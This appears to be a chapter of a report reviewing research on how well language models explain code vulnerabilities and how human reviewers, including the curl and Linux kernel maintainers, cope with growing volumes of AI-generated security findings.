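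Some recent evaluations of such text are very favourable. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations averaged 1.94 out of 2 in a manual review, with full marks in 93.6% of evaluations. GPT-4.1 Mini did slightly worse, and 6.8% of its explanations scored zero for correctness. The models that were worse at finding flaws also made more mistakes in explaining them.

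In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models vulnerable and fixed versions of code for 114 known flaws and compared each model's stated cause with the documented one. In 30.3% of the correct verdicts, the reasoning was wrong. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified a function as vulnerable but blamed a call to `sprintf`. The real flaw was a call to `strncpy`, which the model had described as "good practice". A developer who followed that explanation would probably change the wrong line and leave the flaw in place.

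GPT-5 made the comparisons, and people who checked 400 of its judgements found errors in 9% of the mismatches and 1.5% of the matches. Errors of that size would change the 30.3% only slightly. The choice of models matters more. The ten included GPT-3.5 and a Llama model with only three billion parameters, so the average probably overstates the problem for the best current models. Still, the `strncpy` mistake came from a much stronger model in a separate example.

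Even a true explanation may not be faithful to the model's reasoning. Johnson and colleagues point to earlier research in which features of the prompt changed models' answers, while the models' written reasoning sounded convincing but never mentioned those features. An engineer can roughly test for this. If the explanation for flagging the order query is the missing placeholder, she can add the placeholder and ask again in a new session. If the verdict is still "vulnerable", the missing placeholder can't have been the whole reason.

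### VERA and the stale comment

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Carnegie Mellon University, presents VERA (Vulnerability Explanation Reasoning Auditor), a system intended to make a model's explanation easier to check. The model fills in a structured record of claims, which VERA then checks against the code.

Their main example is a use-after-free, a flaw in which a program releases a piece of memory and then uses it again. By that time the memory may hold something else, possibly data that an attacker has chosen. The program removes an old entry from a cache in these steps:

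1. It looks up the entry.
2. It calls a removal function, next to a comment that the function removes the entry.
3. It reduces the count of how many parts of the program are using the entry.
4. If the count is zero, it releases the memory for the entry and its name.
5. It writes the entry's name to a log.

The flaw is in step 5, which reads a name that step 4 may already have released. The comment in step 2 no longer describes the code, because the removal function only deletes a key from an index and releases no memory. The model relied on the comment, concluded that step 2 released the entry, and reported step 3 as the use-after-free. It identified the correct type of flaw but the wrong cause. A second model that reviewed the explanation accepted the same comment and found nothing wrong. A developer who trusted the models might move the removal call later and leave the logging error in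 step 5 unfixed.

VERA's record has four blocks. The first lists the relevant variables and the operations on them. The second lists the possible paths through the code and how each operation changes a variable's state, for example from "allocated" to "freed". The third gives a judgement on each type of flaw, and the fourth gives the verdict. In the example, the record lists the removal function as releasing the entry and leaves out both real releases and the logging step. An ordinary program can find these omissions by comparing the record with the code. The comment doesn't affect this check because the program looks only for known memory operations.

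The shop could use a similar record for injection, although VERA does not cover that flaw. For the page-number query, the record would list the web address as the source, the database query as the destination, and "nothing checks the text in between" as a separate claim. The engineer could disprove that claim by reading one function.

VERA checks for eight types of failure. The researchers tested it by planting errors of each type in records and counting how many it caught. The ranges below cover different types of flaw. For the two checks that rely mainly on a language model, they also cover three judging models.

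| Failure | What is wrong with the record | Planted errors that VERA caught |
|---|---|---|
| Scope error | It omits or invents a variable or operation, or has the wrong starting state | 53–68% |
| External assumption | It treats an unsupported belief about other code as fact | 20–100% |
| State transition error | It has the wrong change of state, or the wrong order | 100% |
| Alias error | It misses that two names refer to the same memory | 17–100% |
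| Incomplete trace | It skips a step that matters | 59–71% |
| Path fabrication | It relies on a route that the program cannot take | 100% |
| Dead code reliance | It cites code that never runs | 44–91% |
| Verdict inconsistency | The conclusion contradicts the steps | 100% |

Hu and colleagues give the figure for incomplete traces as 91.5% in their text but 59 to 71% in their table. The perfect score for path fabrication does not rule out invented paths, because VERA checks only that every path in the trace also appears in the record's own list of paths. A model that invents a path and also lists it will pass.

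### How often correct verdicts hide bad reasoning

The preprint reports that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the results table does not support this as stated. The figure comes from a manual audit in which two security experts read four models' free-text explanations for 64 pairs of functions, each pair consisting of a function with a use-after-free and its fixed version.

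| Model | Called both versions vulnerable | Cited outside knowledge | Share of those citations that were wrong | Made unverifiable claims about other code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 2% | too few to calculate | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33% | 0% | none | 28% |
| Gemma 4 | 58% | 0% | none | 22% |
| Sonnet 5 | 42% | 44% | 61% | 34% |

The figure closest to 60% is Sonnet 5's 61%, the share of its outside citations (such as references to published flaws) that were wrong. It cited outside knowledge in 44% of its answers, so wrong citations affected roughly 27% of them. Even if no answer had both a wrong citation and an unverifiable claim, the share with either would be about 61% for Sonnet 5 and at most 28% for the other three models. The table also covers all answers, not only those with correct verdicts. Similarly, the text gives "up to 80%" as the share of pairs in which models called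 both versions vulnerable, but the highest figure in the table is 58%.

The results in the table are still worrying. In a third to more than half of the pairs, the verdict stayed the same after developers had removed the flaw. In those pairs, even if the explanation for the vulnerable version named the real flaw, that flaw can't have been the model's only reason for its verdict. In another case, Sonnet 5 called a function safe because, by "an accepted kernel convention", other code would always pass it valid data, but nothing in the code it had been given showed this.

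The larger experiment applied VERA itself to records from six models, covering 851 pairs of functions and five types of memory and resource flaw. Failures were about as common in records with correct verdicts as in those with incorrect ones. VERA found scope errors in 51% of the correct group and 48% of the incorrect group, state transition errors in 39% of both, and verdict inconsistencies in 64% and 59% respectively. Hu and colleagues conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons.

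Their numbers fit that conclusion, but the record is a demanding form, and some of the failures may be mistakes in filling it in that had little to do with how the model reached its verdict. Either way, the result undermines one proposed use, filtering out unreliable reports before an analyst acts on them. If a team had 100 correct and 100 incorrect verdicts and discarded every record with a verdict inconsistency, it would lose 64 of the correct verdicts and only 59 of the incorrect ones. VERA's flags are more useful for showing an engineer which claims to check.

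The preprint also reports that a language model judging free text missed 87% of the reasoning errors that VERA exposed. This comparison treats VERA's flags as correct, so any false alarms it raised count as the judge's misses. In addition, the judge read a model's free text, while VERA read a structured record that the model had produced separately, so an error in one might not appear in the other.

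All this evidence concerns C and C++ functions that the models saw without the rest of the project's code. An agent that could open that code would have to guess less about what other functions do. The four models in the manual audit were right in only 46 to 60% of cases, where random guessing would give 50%, so their explanations may be worse than those for findings an agent has reproduced. The experiments included no injection or business logic flaws.

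VERA does not test faithfulness directly. A model could reach its verdict from a familiar pattern, then fill in a record that is accurate and consistent, and VERA would detect no error. In 32% of 777 pairs, the vulnerable and fixed versions produced exactly the same failures. This is the closest evidence on faithfulness, and it suggests that the model was responding to something other than the flaw. However, the two versions share most of their code, so some repeated mistakes are expected.

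### What a reader can check

The kinds of explanation differ most in how much work it takes to discover that they are wrong and in what the reader still doesn't know after checking.

| Explanation | What the engineer can check | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and trace | Whether the route exists and whether anything on it makes the text harmless | Whether there are flaws that the rules don't cover |
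| Contribution scores | Whether the model responded to relevant lines | Whether those lines are dangerous, and why |
| Counterfactual | Whether the change reverses the verdict | Whether the changed code is safe |
| Free text | Each claim, once she has found the code it refers to | Which steps are missing, and whether the model used these reasons |
| Structured record | Each claim separately, some of them automatically | Whether the model reached its verdict this way |

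For a single finding, a trace or a structured record will usually help the engineer most, because both lead her to particular lines of code. Scores and counterfactuals are better suited to someone deciding whether to adopt a model, since they can show that its output tends to depend on features such as variable names. Free text is the easiest to read, but the engineer has to do most of the checking herself.

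A structured record could also help with flaws that a tool fails to report, such as the one in the delivery list, for which the analyser produces no trace. If a model had to fill in a record even for code it considered safe, the record might include the claim that text from the shop's own database is harmless, and a reviewer could spot the mistake. But the shop would then have a record for every query in its code, and someone would have to find the time to read them.

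## How explanations change what people decide

An engineer can make the wrong decision even when she has an explanation she can check. Researchers who test explanations on people measure several outcomes, including understanding (knowing what a finding claims and how an attack would work), correct triage (deciding correctly whether the flaw is real), correct fixing (removing the flaw while keeping the program working), and trust in the tool. A tool can improve one of these without improving the others.

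In the shop, a developer could learn from a good explanation how SQL injection works, still wrongly accept the page-number finding, and then write a sound fix for a query that didn't need one. She would do well on understanding and fixing but badly on triage. Her trust in the tool might go up or down.

### Two versions of one explanation tool

Johnson and colleagues measured all of these except understanding, for which they asked only whether the explanations were clear. Their tool, SAFE (Static Analysis Findings Explainer), runs inside a code editor and explains a static analyser's findings. They ran two studies to prepare for the main experiment.

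In the first study, 20 students and professionals judged from screenshots whether findings were real. They used an early prototype with explanations by GPT-4, and Qodana, an existing analyser with its own messages. They rated the prototype's explanations 4.24 out of 6 on average, against 3.45 for Qodana's, and 13 of the 20 preferred the prototype. But their judgements were no more accurate overall with the prototype. The ten people who started with it were right 52% of the time with it and 56% with Qodana. The ten who started with Qodana were right 30% of the time with the prototype and 24% with Qodana. The researchers attribute the large gap between the groups to the order of the tools, but with only ten people in each, one group may have been better at the task.

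The second was a workshop in which 19 people from industry and research tried the first full version of SAFE. They wanted a very short summary, fixes based on their own code and a clearer link between the explanation and the data-flow trace. Six of them completed a survey. The most experienced of the six rated the tool "rather not useful" but gave its explanations the highest trust rating of anyone, mainly because of the established analyser behind them.

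The researchers then redesigned SAFE. The old version sent a single request to a language model and let the user choose a beginner, intermediate or advanced explanation. The new one opens with a one-sentence summary, shows the details when the user clicks, and links each step of the trace to a line of code. It also uses the agent that consults the rule and the project's code.

Twenty-four people used both versions on a Java web application from a security training course. They had 15 minutes with each version to judge five findings, some real and some false, and to propose fixes. In the table, *p* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally good.

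| Outcome | Old version | New version | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability score, out of 100 | 77.3 | 85.0 | .011 |
| Correct verdicts | 46% | 53% | .59 |
| Correct fixes for real flaws | 19% | 41% | .069 |
| Typical time per finding | 5.1 minutes | 4.7 minutes | .21 |

Usability is the only clear improvement, and its statistical significance depends on whether one corrects for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers who test many hypotheses are likely to find some differences by chance, so they often make this correction. Johnson and colleagues did so for five questions about participants' opinions, and none of those differences remained significant. They did not correct the usability result. A similar correction across their seven hypotheses would raise its *p* to about .08, above the usual .05 threshold.

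The most promising result for security is the one for fixes. Two researchers graded each proposed fix on a four-level scale without knowing which version the participant had used. The odds of a better grade were 2.6 times as high with the new version, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.93 to 7.09, so the redesign may have made no difference or a very large one. About half of the proposals were missing from the forms, so the graders took them from transcripts of what participants had said aloud.

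For triage, the researchers call the result uninformative rather than evidence that the versions are equally good. They are right, because most participants got through only two or three findings with each version and together gave 124 of a possible 240 verdicts. Accuracy also depended more on the set of findings than on the version. Participants were right on 41% of one set and 64% of the other.

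The low accuracy with both versions is more worrying than the lack of a difference between them. Even after excluding "unsure" answers, which had been counted as wrong, participants were right only 56% of the time with the old version and 63% with the new one, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Fourteen of the 24 had never used a static analyser and half had less than a year of experience with Java, so security engineers would probably do better. But SAFE is meant for inexperienced developers, and a detailed explanation did not make them good at recognising false positives.

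### Why trust did not rise

Participants also rated the statement "I trust the tool's assessment of the vulnerabilities" on a five-point scale. The average was 0.04 points higher for the new version, the smallest change on any opinion question, although the researchers had linked the explanations to the code partly to make them more trustworthy.

The closing interviews suggest a reason. Participants based their trust on their own reading of the code and valued the trace because it took them to the right lines quickly. Six said that the trace or the marks in the code raised their confidence. Two said that the marks made the work easier but did not make the tool's assessment more believable. Another trusted the tool on simple findings but expected it to invent something for difficult ones.

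In 20 of the 24 interviews, participants wanted the tool to find and explain flaws but wanted a developer to make the final judgement. Some wanted to keep the knowledge they gain from reviewing findings, and others cited the analyser's false positives. Three said they would have to answer for the code themselves.

This account of trust is plausible but tentative. Only 11 of the sessions included a question about how the evidence had affected trust, and the two people who coded the interviews agreed on just 47% of the passages they compared.

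It may also be good that trust did not rise. About half of the findings participants judged were false positives, so clearer explanations alone were not a good reason to trust the analyser more.

The same question about trust can also mean different things to different people. For *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (2024), Wang, Cheng and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in 2022. One trusted an AI tool even though its code might not run, because the developer could always adjust it. This developer trusted the tool to be useful, which is compatible with checking everything it produces. Someone with the same attitude could give SAFE a high rating and still reject many of its findings.

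### Preferred explanations and useful ones

In *How vulnerability explanations help software practitioners confirm and fix code vulnerabilities*, Al Debeyan, Hall and colleagues (2026) gave 99 practitioners exercises with code labelled "vulnerable" and compared four kinds of explanation: the vulnerable lines, the type of flaw, a short text and a long text. All four helped people confirm and fix flaws. The practitioners did best with the short text, though they said they preferred the long one.

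They were also willing to accept slightly lower precision and recall in return for richer explanations. If "richer" means longer, they could end up with a less accurate tool and less helpful explanations. The usage logs for the new version of SAFE are also evidence for keeping explanations short, since 12 of 16 participants opened the brief notes on individual steps of the trace and only 6 ever opened the long "deep dive".

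Mamede, Campos and colleagues, in *Interpretable Vulnerability Detection Reports*, tested whether a better layout helps. Their tool, SECGen, uses GPT-4o to rewrite warnings from the static analyser CodeQL under fixed headings. Each report explains what the flaw is, where it is, why it matters and how an attacker could use it, then suggests a fix. Twenty-five participants, mostly graduate students, worked on three C programs of about 100 lines each. They had a SECGen report for one program, CodeQL's own output for another, and a report from Amazon's AI assistant, AmazonQ, for the third.

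The participants understood the flaws about equally well with SECGen and with CodeQL, and the two reports were about equally useful for answering questions. Participants wrote better fixes with SECGen, but the paper describes the difference inconsistently. People with CodeQL's output were more likely to write a patch that failed to remove the flaw, according to the results table, or one that removed the flaw but changed how the program worked, according to the text. The layout may not be the reason for SECGen's advantage, because only SECGen's reports included a suggested patch, so some participants probably started from a nearly complete fix.

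Mamede and colleagues also report that developers needed only 67% as much time with SECGen as with CodeQL, but this figure is unreliable. It comes from a statistical model that estimates 211 seconds for a correct fix with SECGen and 316 with CodeQL. The 211-second estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of 275 seconds. For one of the other programs, the same model gives a time of minus 105 seconds for participants with no security experience who used a SECGen report.

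Wijekoon and Wiratunga tested their counterfactuals on IT workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. One group of 78 saw counterfactuals and another of 68 saw lines highlighted by LIME. Participants said which lines of three Java examples they would change, then saw the explanation and answered again.

Before the explanation, only about a third of the lines participants named were right. Afterwards, the counterfactual group moved further towards the right lines than the LIME group, partly because a counterfactual shows the corrected lines, which participants could copy. The explanation helped detect the flaw according to 66.7% of answers in the counterfactual group and 62.7% in the LIME group, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also conclude that counterfactuals reduced mental effort on complex code. The questionnaire didn't ask about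 effort, so they inferred this from how helpful participants found the explanations for longer examples. Only 21 of the 146 participants answered every question.

*Bug Detective and Quality Coach* (Buono, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports what 58 people, 40 of them students, said in six group discussions about what they would want from AI tools that detect bugs. They worked from written scenarios without using a tool, so their answers are about preferences. All six groups wanted explanations to appear only on request, though four made an exception for critical bugs. All six also wanted to know a bug's impact, but only three asked for the AI's reasoning or its confidence. One participant suggested hiding explanations by default when the AI's confidence was low. That would keep the screen tidy but hide the explanations for the findings that most need checking.

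### When an explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing

The main objection to explanations is that they may persuade people to accept wrong answers. An experiment can measure this over-reliance only if the AI is sometimes wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked people to solve tasks from three datasets with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's recommendations improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

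Bansal and colleagues also point out that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone did better than both people working without it and people working with its help. In that situation, people can score higher simply by agreeing with the AI more often.

Suppose an engineer accepts 70% of a tool's findings, and explanations raise this to 90% without helping her tell real findings from false ones. The effect on 100 findings depends on how many are real.

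| Real findings out of 100 | Correct decisions before and after | False findings accepted before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 66, then 82 | 7, then 9 |
| 50 | 50, then 50 | 35, then 45 |
| 20 | 38, then 26 | 56, then 72 |

The explanations appear to help a lot when the tool is accurate, even though the engineer has become worse at catching mistakes. They do obvious harm when the tool is poor. When half of the tool's findings are real, her accuracy stays exactly the same, so it doesn't reveal the harm.

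About half of the findings in the SAFE experiment were real. The new version could therefore have made people accept more false findings, or reject more real ones, without producing a clear difference in overall accuracy. Johnson and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for real and false findings. Other researchers could calculate it from the published data, which include each verdict and the correct answer, but only from a small number of verdicts.

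SAFE has to explain even the analyser's wrong verdicts. In *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, Johnson, Fomina and colleagues (2025) had four security trainers rate explanations from SAFE's first version. The trainers considered 90% of the explanations accurate and found no invented information. But the researchers noticed that even the explanations of false positives implied that there was a flaw. An explanation can therefore describe the code in a way experts approve of and still point an inexperienced developer towards the wrong decision.

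### Which security studies can measure over-reliance

| Study | Did participants see wrong findings? | What it shows about over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, 24 participants | Yes, about half of those judged | Little, without separate results for false findings |
| SECGen, 25 participants | Yes, AmazonQ's reports on two of the three programs | A few cases in which people noticed the mistake |
| Counterfactuals, 146 participants | No, every example was vulnerable | Nothing |
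| Four forms of explanation, 99 participants | None mentioned in the published summary | Nothing, unless some labels were wrong |
| Design workshops, 58 participants | No, they did not use a tool | Nothing |

When every example contains a flaw, a participant who believes whatever the tool reports will always be right. The counterfactual study can therefore show whether an explanation helps people find and fix a real flaw, but not whether it makes them too trusting. The same limit applies to Al Debeyan and colleagues' measure of success, which was whether people confirmed that labelled code was truly vulnerable.

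Mamede and colleagues provide the most direct look at how people respond to a wrong report. AmazonQ missed the real flaw in the first and third programs and reported something else. On the first program, only participants with some security experience noticed the mistake. Four novices also spotted AmazonQ's mistakes, but only after reading reports from SECGen and CodeQL. The researchers suggest that the novices may have learned what to look for from these clearer reports, but say they need more data to confirm this. All three programs contained the same kind of memory flaw, so the novices may also have learned from the repetition. Nobody wrote a correct patch from an AmazonQ report, even for the second program, where AmazonQ had identified the flaw.

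To settle the question for security, a study would need to show people real and false findings, with and without explanations, and report how often they accepted the false ones. None of the studies in the table does this. The developers who used DeepVulGuard on their own code saw many false alerts, but there was no comparison group without explanations.

### Making mistakes cheap to find

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) presents evidence that explanations can make people less likely to accept an AI's wrong answers. The paper argues that this depends on how hard the task is to do without the AI and how much work it takes to check the explanation. If checking the explanation is nearly as hard as doing the whole task, people have little reason to check it.

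A simple calculation shows how this could work for security findings. Suppose one finding in ten is false, and each false finding that an engineer accepts wastes an hour of a developer's time. Accepting everything unchecked then wastes an average of six minutes per finding. A check that always exposes the mistake saves time only if it takes less than six minutes. Checks as slow as the 25-minute ones in *Sifting the Noise* would take more time than they saved, so an engineer who skipped them wouldn't necessarily be lazy. But if a trace takes her to the whole-number check in the page-number query within two minutes, looking is worthwhile.

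A slow check is justified when a mistake would do more harm, as when a filter has wrongly dismissed the order-page flaw. But an engineer may not know which kind of mistake she is facing, and she may still choose the quicker option when she has many findings to review.

An explanation also has to be easy to check in a way that can reveal the error. If the filter's explanation is that visitors can't type an order reference, the engineer can open the page and disprove it in seconds. If the explanation is only that "other parts of the application validate this value", it is just as quick to read, but she may have to search the whole project to find out that it is wrong.

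The two sides of the dispute are therefore compatible. An explanation that makes a recommendation more persuasive but no easier to test is likely to make people accept both right and wrong answers more often. An explanation that leads quickly to decisive evidence may reduce over-reliance. Both results come from research on AI-assisted decisions in general, so applying them to security findings is an inference. The SAFE interviews offer some support, since participants valued the trace as a quick way to reach the code but still relied on their own reading of the code.

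### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach is to make people think before they accept the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) calls features that do this "cognitive forcing functions" and reports that they reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations alone. Wang and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, give the example of delaying the AI's output. In a stricter version, the user records her own answer before seeing the AI's. If the AI's answer differs from hers, she has to find out why, whereas someone who sees the AI's answer first may never form her own opinion.

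*To Trust or to Think* reports a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. A company that picks the design its users say they prefer may therefore pick the less effective one. People with a high "need for cognition" (roughly, people who enjoy effortful thinking) also benefited more than others, so a team should not expect every engineer to benefit equally.

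Both groups in Wijekoon and Wiratunga's study also answered before they saw an explanation, so the results cannot show whether that order helped.

In application security, it is hard to hide the tool's answer completely, because an engineer reviewing a finding already knows that the tool has flagged a possible problem. The tool can still hold back its explanation and confidence score until she has read the code and recorded a verdict. This is likely to be slower, and if the explanation is a trace that leads straight to the relevant line, hiding it also removes the easiest way to check the finding. It would make more sense to show the trace at once and hold back only the argument and the score.

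The method suits a filter better, because a filter marks some alarms to keep and others to dismiss. A team could give an engineer a mixed sample of both and hide the filter's verdicts until she has judged the alarms. The sample should favour the types of flaw that the filter often gets wrong, so that the team keeps most of the time the filter saves.

Severity ratings are probably the easiest place to start. An engineer who has confirmed a flaw already knows the code and has to rate the damage anyway, so doing it before seeing the model's rating takes little extra time. This could help considerably, because reviewers of Claude Mythos Preview's findings often disagreed with its high severity ratings.

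## Human review of findings: workload and attention

An explanation that is easy to check helps an engineer only if she opens the finding and has time to think about it. In 2026, many reviewers had too little time because AI tools could produce plausible security findings much faster than anyone could read them. Reviewers who do have time may also stop checking closely when a tool is usually right.

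### What a reviewer does with a finding

Suppose an agent reports the flaw in the shop's delivery list and adds a short explanation. A competent reviewer reads the code path herself, from the form where a customer types a delivery note, through the table that stores it, to the nightly program that pastes it into a query. She then checks whether an attacker can reach that path, and finds that one can, because anyone with an account can save a note and the program runs every night. To reproduce the flaw, she saves a malicious note on a test copy, starts the nightly program by hand, and checks that the result is what the finding predicted and not an unrelated error.

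The damage the flaw could do depends on the system around it. If the nightly program's database account can only read delivery addresses, an attacker might copy the list. If the account can also delete tables, an attacker could use the same flaw to destroy the shop's records. An agent that has only the source code may be unable to determine which account the program uses.

Finally, the reviewer records her decision and the reason for it, because the word "closed" alone is little use to a colleague who receives the same finding a month later. If the record for the page-number finding names the function that rejects everything except whole numbers, the colleague can confirm the decision in a minute and will know to reopen the finding if a developer changes that function.

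Maintainers of software that other people build on have more to do. In *The pressure*, Daniel Stenberg (2026), curl's founder and one of its lead developers, describes the work involved in each report: verifying the claim, judging its importance, writing a patch, working out when the bug entered the code and writing a public advisory, all while discussing it with the reporter and the rest of the security team. A reviewer also has to know what the software is supposed to do. Stenberg complains on his blog that people often report strange behaviour that curl's documentation already describes or warns against.

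### Sixty findings a day

If a tool raises 60 findings a day and each takes 20 minutes to review, a team needs 20 hours of review a day. Two reviewers who can each spend six hours on it have 12 hours, which is enough for 36 findings. The other 24 go into the backlog, which reaches 480 after 20 working days. With a third reviewer, the backlog would still grow by six findings a day.

If machine checks remove 70% of the findings, 18 a day remain. Reviewing them would take six hours, leaving the two reviewers with half their time free. In practice they would probably have less free time, because the checks tend to remove the findings that are easiest to dismiss. If the remaining 18 take 40 minutes each, they fill all 12 hours. Some projects need even longer. heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* reports that curl's security team spent a few hours on five findings. Findings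 also arrive unevenly, and a team that is fully occupied on an average day has no time to catch up after a busy one.

Without machine checks, the team could still review all 60 findings by spending only 12 minutes on each. But reading the explanation and recording a verdict would take about as long as before, so the reviewer would have to save most of the time on tracing the code and reproducing the flaw. Those steps give her evidence of her own, and without them she has to decide mainly on how convincing the finding sounds.

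The table compares the two approaches on a day when 20 of the 60 findings are real. It uses invented figures for the share of real flaws a reviewer recognises, 95% when she has 20 minutes and 85% when she has 12.

| | 20 minutes each | 12 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reviewed | 36 | 60 |
| Real flaws among them | 12 | 20 |
| Real flaws recognised | about 11 | 17 |
| Real flaws wrongly closed | fewer than 1 | 3 |
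| Real flaws still waiting | 8 | 0 |

The hurried team wrongly closes three real flaws a day, and nobody has a reason to look at them again. A manager would probably still think it was doing better, because it recognises more flaws and has no backlog. The slower team's eight unreviewed flaws stay in its backlog and can still be caught. If the team never gets to them, though, they are missed too, and on these numbers the hurried review is better. A larger drop in accuracy could reverse that result.

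### curl before and after its bounty

During 2025 and early 2026, the curl project received many reports in which a language model had described nonexistent flaws. The project ran a bug bounty, so a false report took the sender almost no effort and might earn money. LWN, a Linux and free software news site, describes several attempts to stop these reports. Asking reporters to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. The project closed the bounty on 1 February 2026.

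The invented reports had largely disappeared by spring, but the total number kept rising. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the volume at about double the 2025 rate. Between 15% and 16% of the reports turned out to be vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024. Nearly all the reports showed signs of AI use. Closing the bounty may have discouraged people who were only after money, but it is unlikely to fully explain the improvement in quality. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend. Better models probably account for much of it.

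Correct reports can take more work than invented ones, because someone has to fix the problem and, if it is a vulnerability, publish an advisory. By mid-April, curl was receiving a report every 20 hours on average, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*. In one week that month, the team received seven reports and confirmed one (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*). By late May, Stenberg was spending nearly all his days on security reports. His wife had raised concerns about his working hours, and he was worried about his colleagues.

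In July the maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and returned to work they had neglected, and paying customers still received support. He thought it unlikely that attackers had benefited, but said it was too early to know. The pause gave the maintainers a break but may not have reduced their work, since reporters could wait until August.

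On 15 September, the curl team received a report of one of the worst flaws in curl for a long time. A researcher at Anthropic had found it with the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Under the right conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading data to it. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and shortened its release schedule by two weeks. It rated the flaw high but not critical, after working out what an attack would require. For example, the upload had to be about 135 kilobytes, and the program had to reserve memory in a particular sequence that varies between systems. An attempted attack would most likely just crash the program.

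### The Linux kernel's security list

The Linux kernel's security team saw a similar change, which Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, described in an online comment in *Significant raise of reports* (wtarreau, 2026). About two years before the comment, the team's private mailing list received two or three reports a week. Over the past year it received about ten a week, and poor AI reports made up the difference. In early 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day. Most of these were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

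Different people were reporting the same bug to the Linux security mailing list almost every day. The list was private, so reporters could not see what others had submitted. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* describes maintainers spending their time on duplicates and referring people to fixes that were already weeks old. Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". He argued that developers should deal with bugs found with AI in public, because other people have probably found them too and they are hardly secret. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes his advice that reporters should also read the documentation and write a patch.

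Many reports also describe bugs that aren't vulnerabilities. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *security bugs* page, most bugs sent to the security team are ordinary ones, reported by people who don't know the kernel's threat model, which sets out the attackers and actions the kernel is meant to resist. Even the actual vulnerabilities are often minor. Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* reports a rise from around 500 CVEs per release to nearly 2,000, but most of these are lower-priority flaws, many of them in old or obscure drivers.

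In May, the kernel developers proposed guidance that moves some of the work from maintainers to reporters. Tarreau (2026), in *[PATCH v2 3/3] Documentation*, asks people who use AI to put a clear summary first, write in plain text and leave out speculation about what an attacker might do. They should also test an input that triggers the bug and a proposed fix. If the AI tool cannot produce a working input, the guidance recommends seriously questioning whether the report is valid. This is reasonable for a team that receives up to ten reports a day, but it will sometimes cast doubt on reports of real flaws. In the AI Cyber Challenge, systems failed to reproduce real flaws for reasons as ordinary as running a test only once.

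curl also asks for working test inputs, and wants the first paragraph to be a brief explanation written by a person. Stenberg says that AI-written reports now run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves. He regards the short introduction as a check on the reporter as well, since anyone who can't explain the flaw in a few sentences probably doesn't understand it.

### When someone else reviews first

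Outside engineers can also help maintainers by reviewing findings first. In Patch the Planet, a June 2026 initiative, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits triaged findings before maintainers saw them. curl had a similar arrangement at about that time. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* reports that a Trail of Bits engineer spent a week on curl, in some form of cooperation with OpenAI, and that this work produced a list of 22 issues. Stenberg does not name the initiative.

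The table compares that list with two batches of findings from Anthropic's tools.

| Batch sent to curl in 2026 | Findings | Vulnerabilities | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Mythos scan, May | 5 | 1 | 1 ordinary bug, 3 false positives |
| Trail of Bits engineer, June | 22 | 1 | Ordinary bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 36 ordinary bugs, 3 that were not bugs, 1 completely wrong |

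The engineer's list did not contain a higher share of vulnerabilities than the others, although the numbers are too small for a fair comparison. An outsider can test whether a bug exists, but the maintainers know better what curl is meant to allow. Stenberg does not say how many candidates the engineer discarded, so the time saved for the maintainers is unknown. At 20 minutes per discarded candidate, the engineer's week saved them about one hour if the 22 came from a list of 25, and about 160 hours if they came from a list of 500.

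The November batch shows how much the success rate depends on the standard used to judge reports. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified something that needed fixing, but only five (11%) described what curl considers a vulnerability. The low figure is partly because the project had by then raised its threshold for low-severity flaws. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. The one completely wrong report had the problem backwards. Its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it warned about, so a reviewer in a hurry could have made curl less safe by accepting it.

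### Does attention fade?

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security operations staff from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. These staff watch networks for attacks and judge alerts under time pressure, which differs from reviewing flaws in source code. But like code reviewers, they have to decide whether to trust a machine's output, and all of them had used language models.

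One manager predicted that review could gradually disappear. Because the model works day after day, people would skip a check to make things easier, then skip it again, until the model was making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. The researchers classified this as something the manager expected, not something that had happened. There was less evidence of actual behaviour, though a few participants admitted that they did not always verify a model's output.

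Participants blamed such lapses on habit, time pressure, fatigue, lack of expertise and persuasive but wrong explanations. They also thought that analysts feel less responsible for a decision they share with an AI system. In almost all the interviews, participants rated over-reliance highest of five risks. But the researchers had chosen those five and had already defined over-reliance for the participants, which may have made it seem more important. Participants may also have exaggerated how carefully they check.

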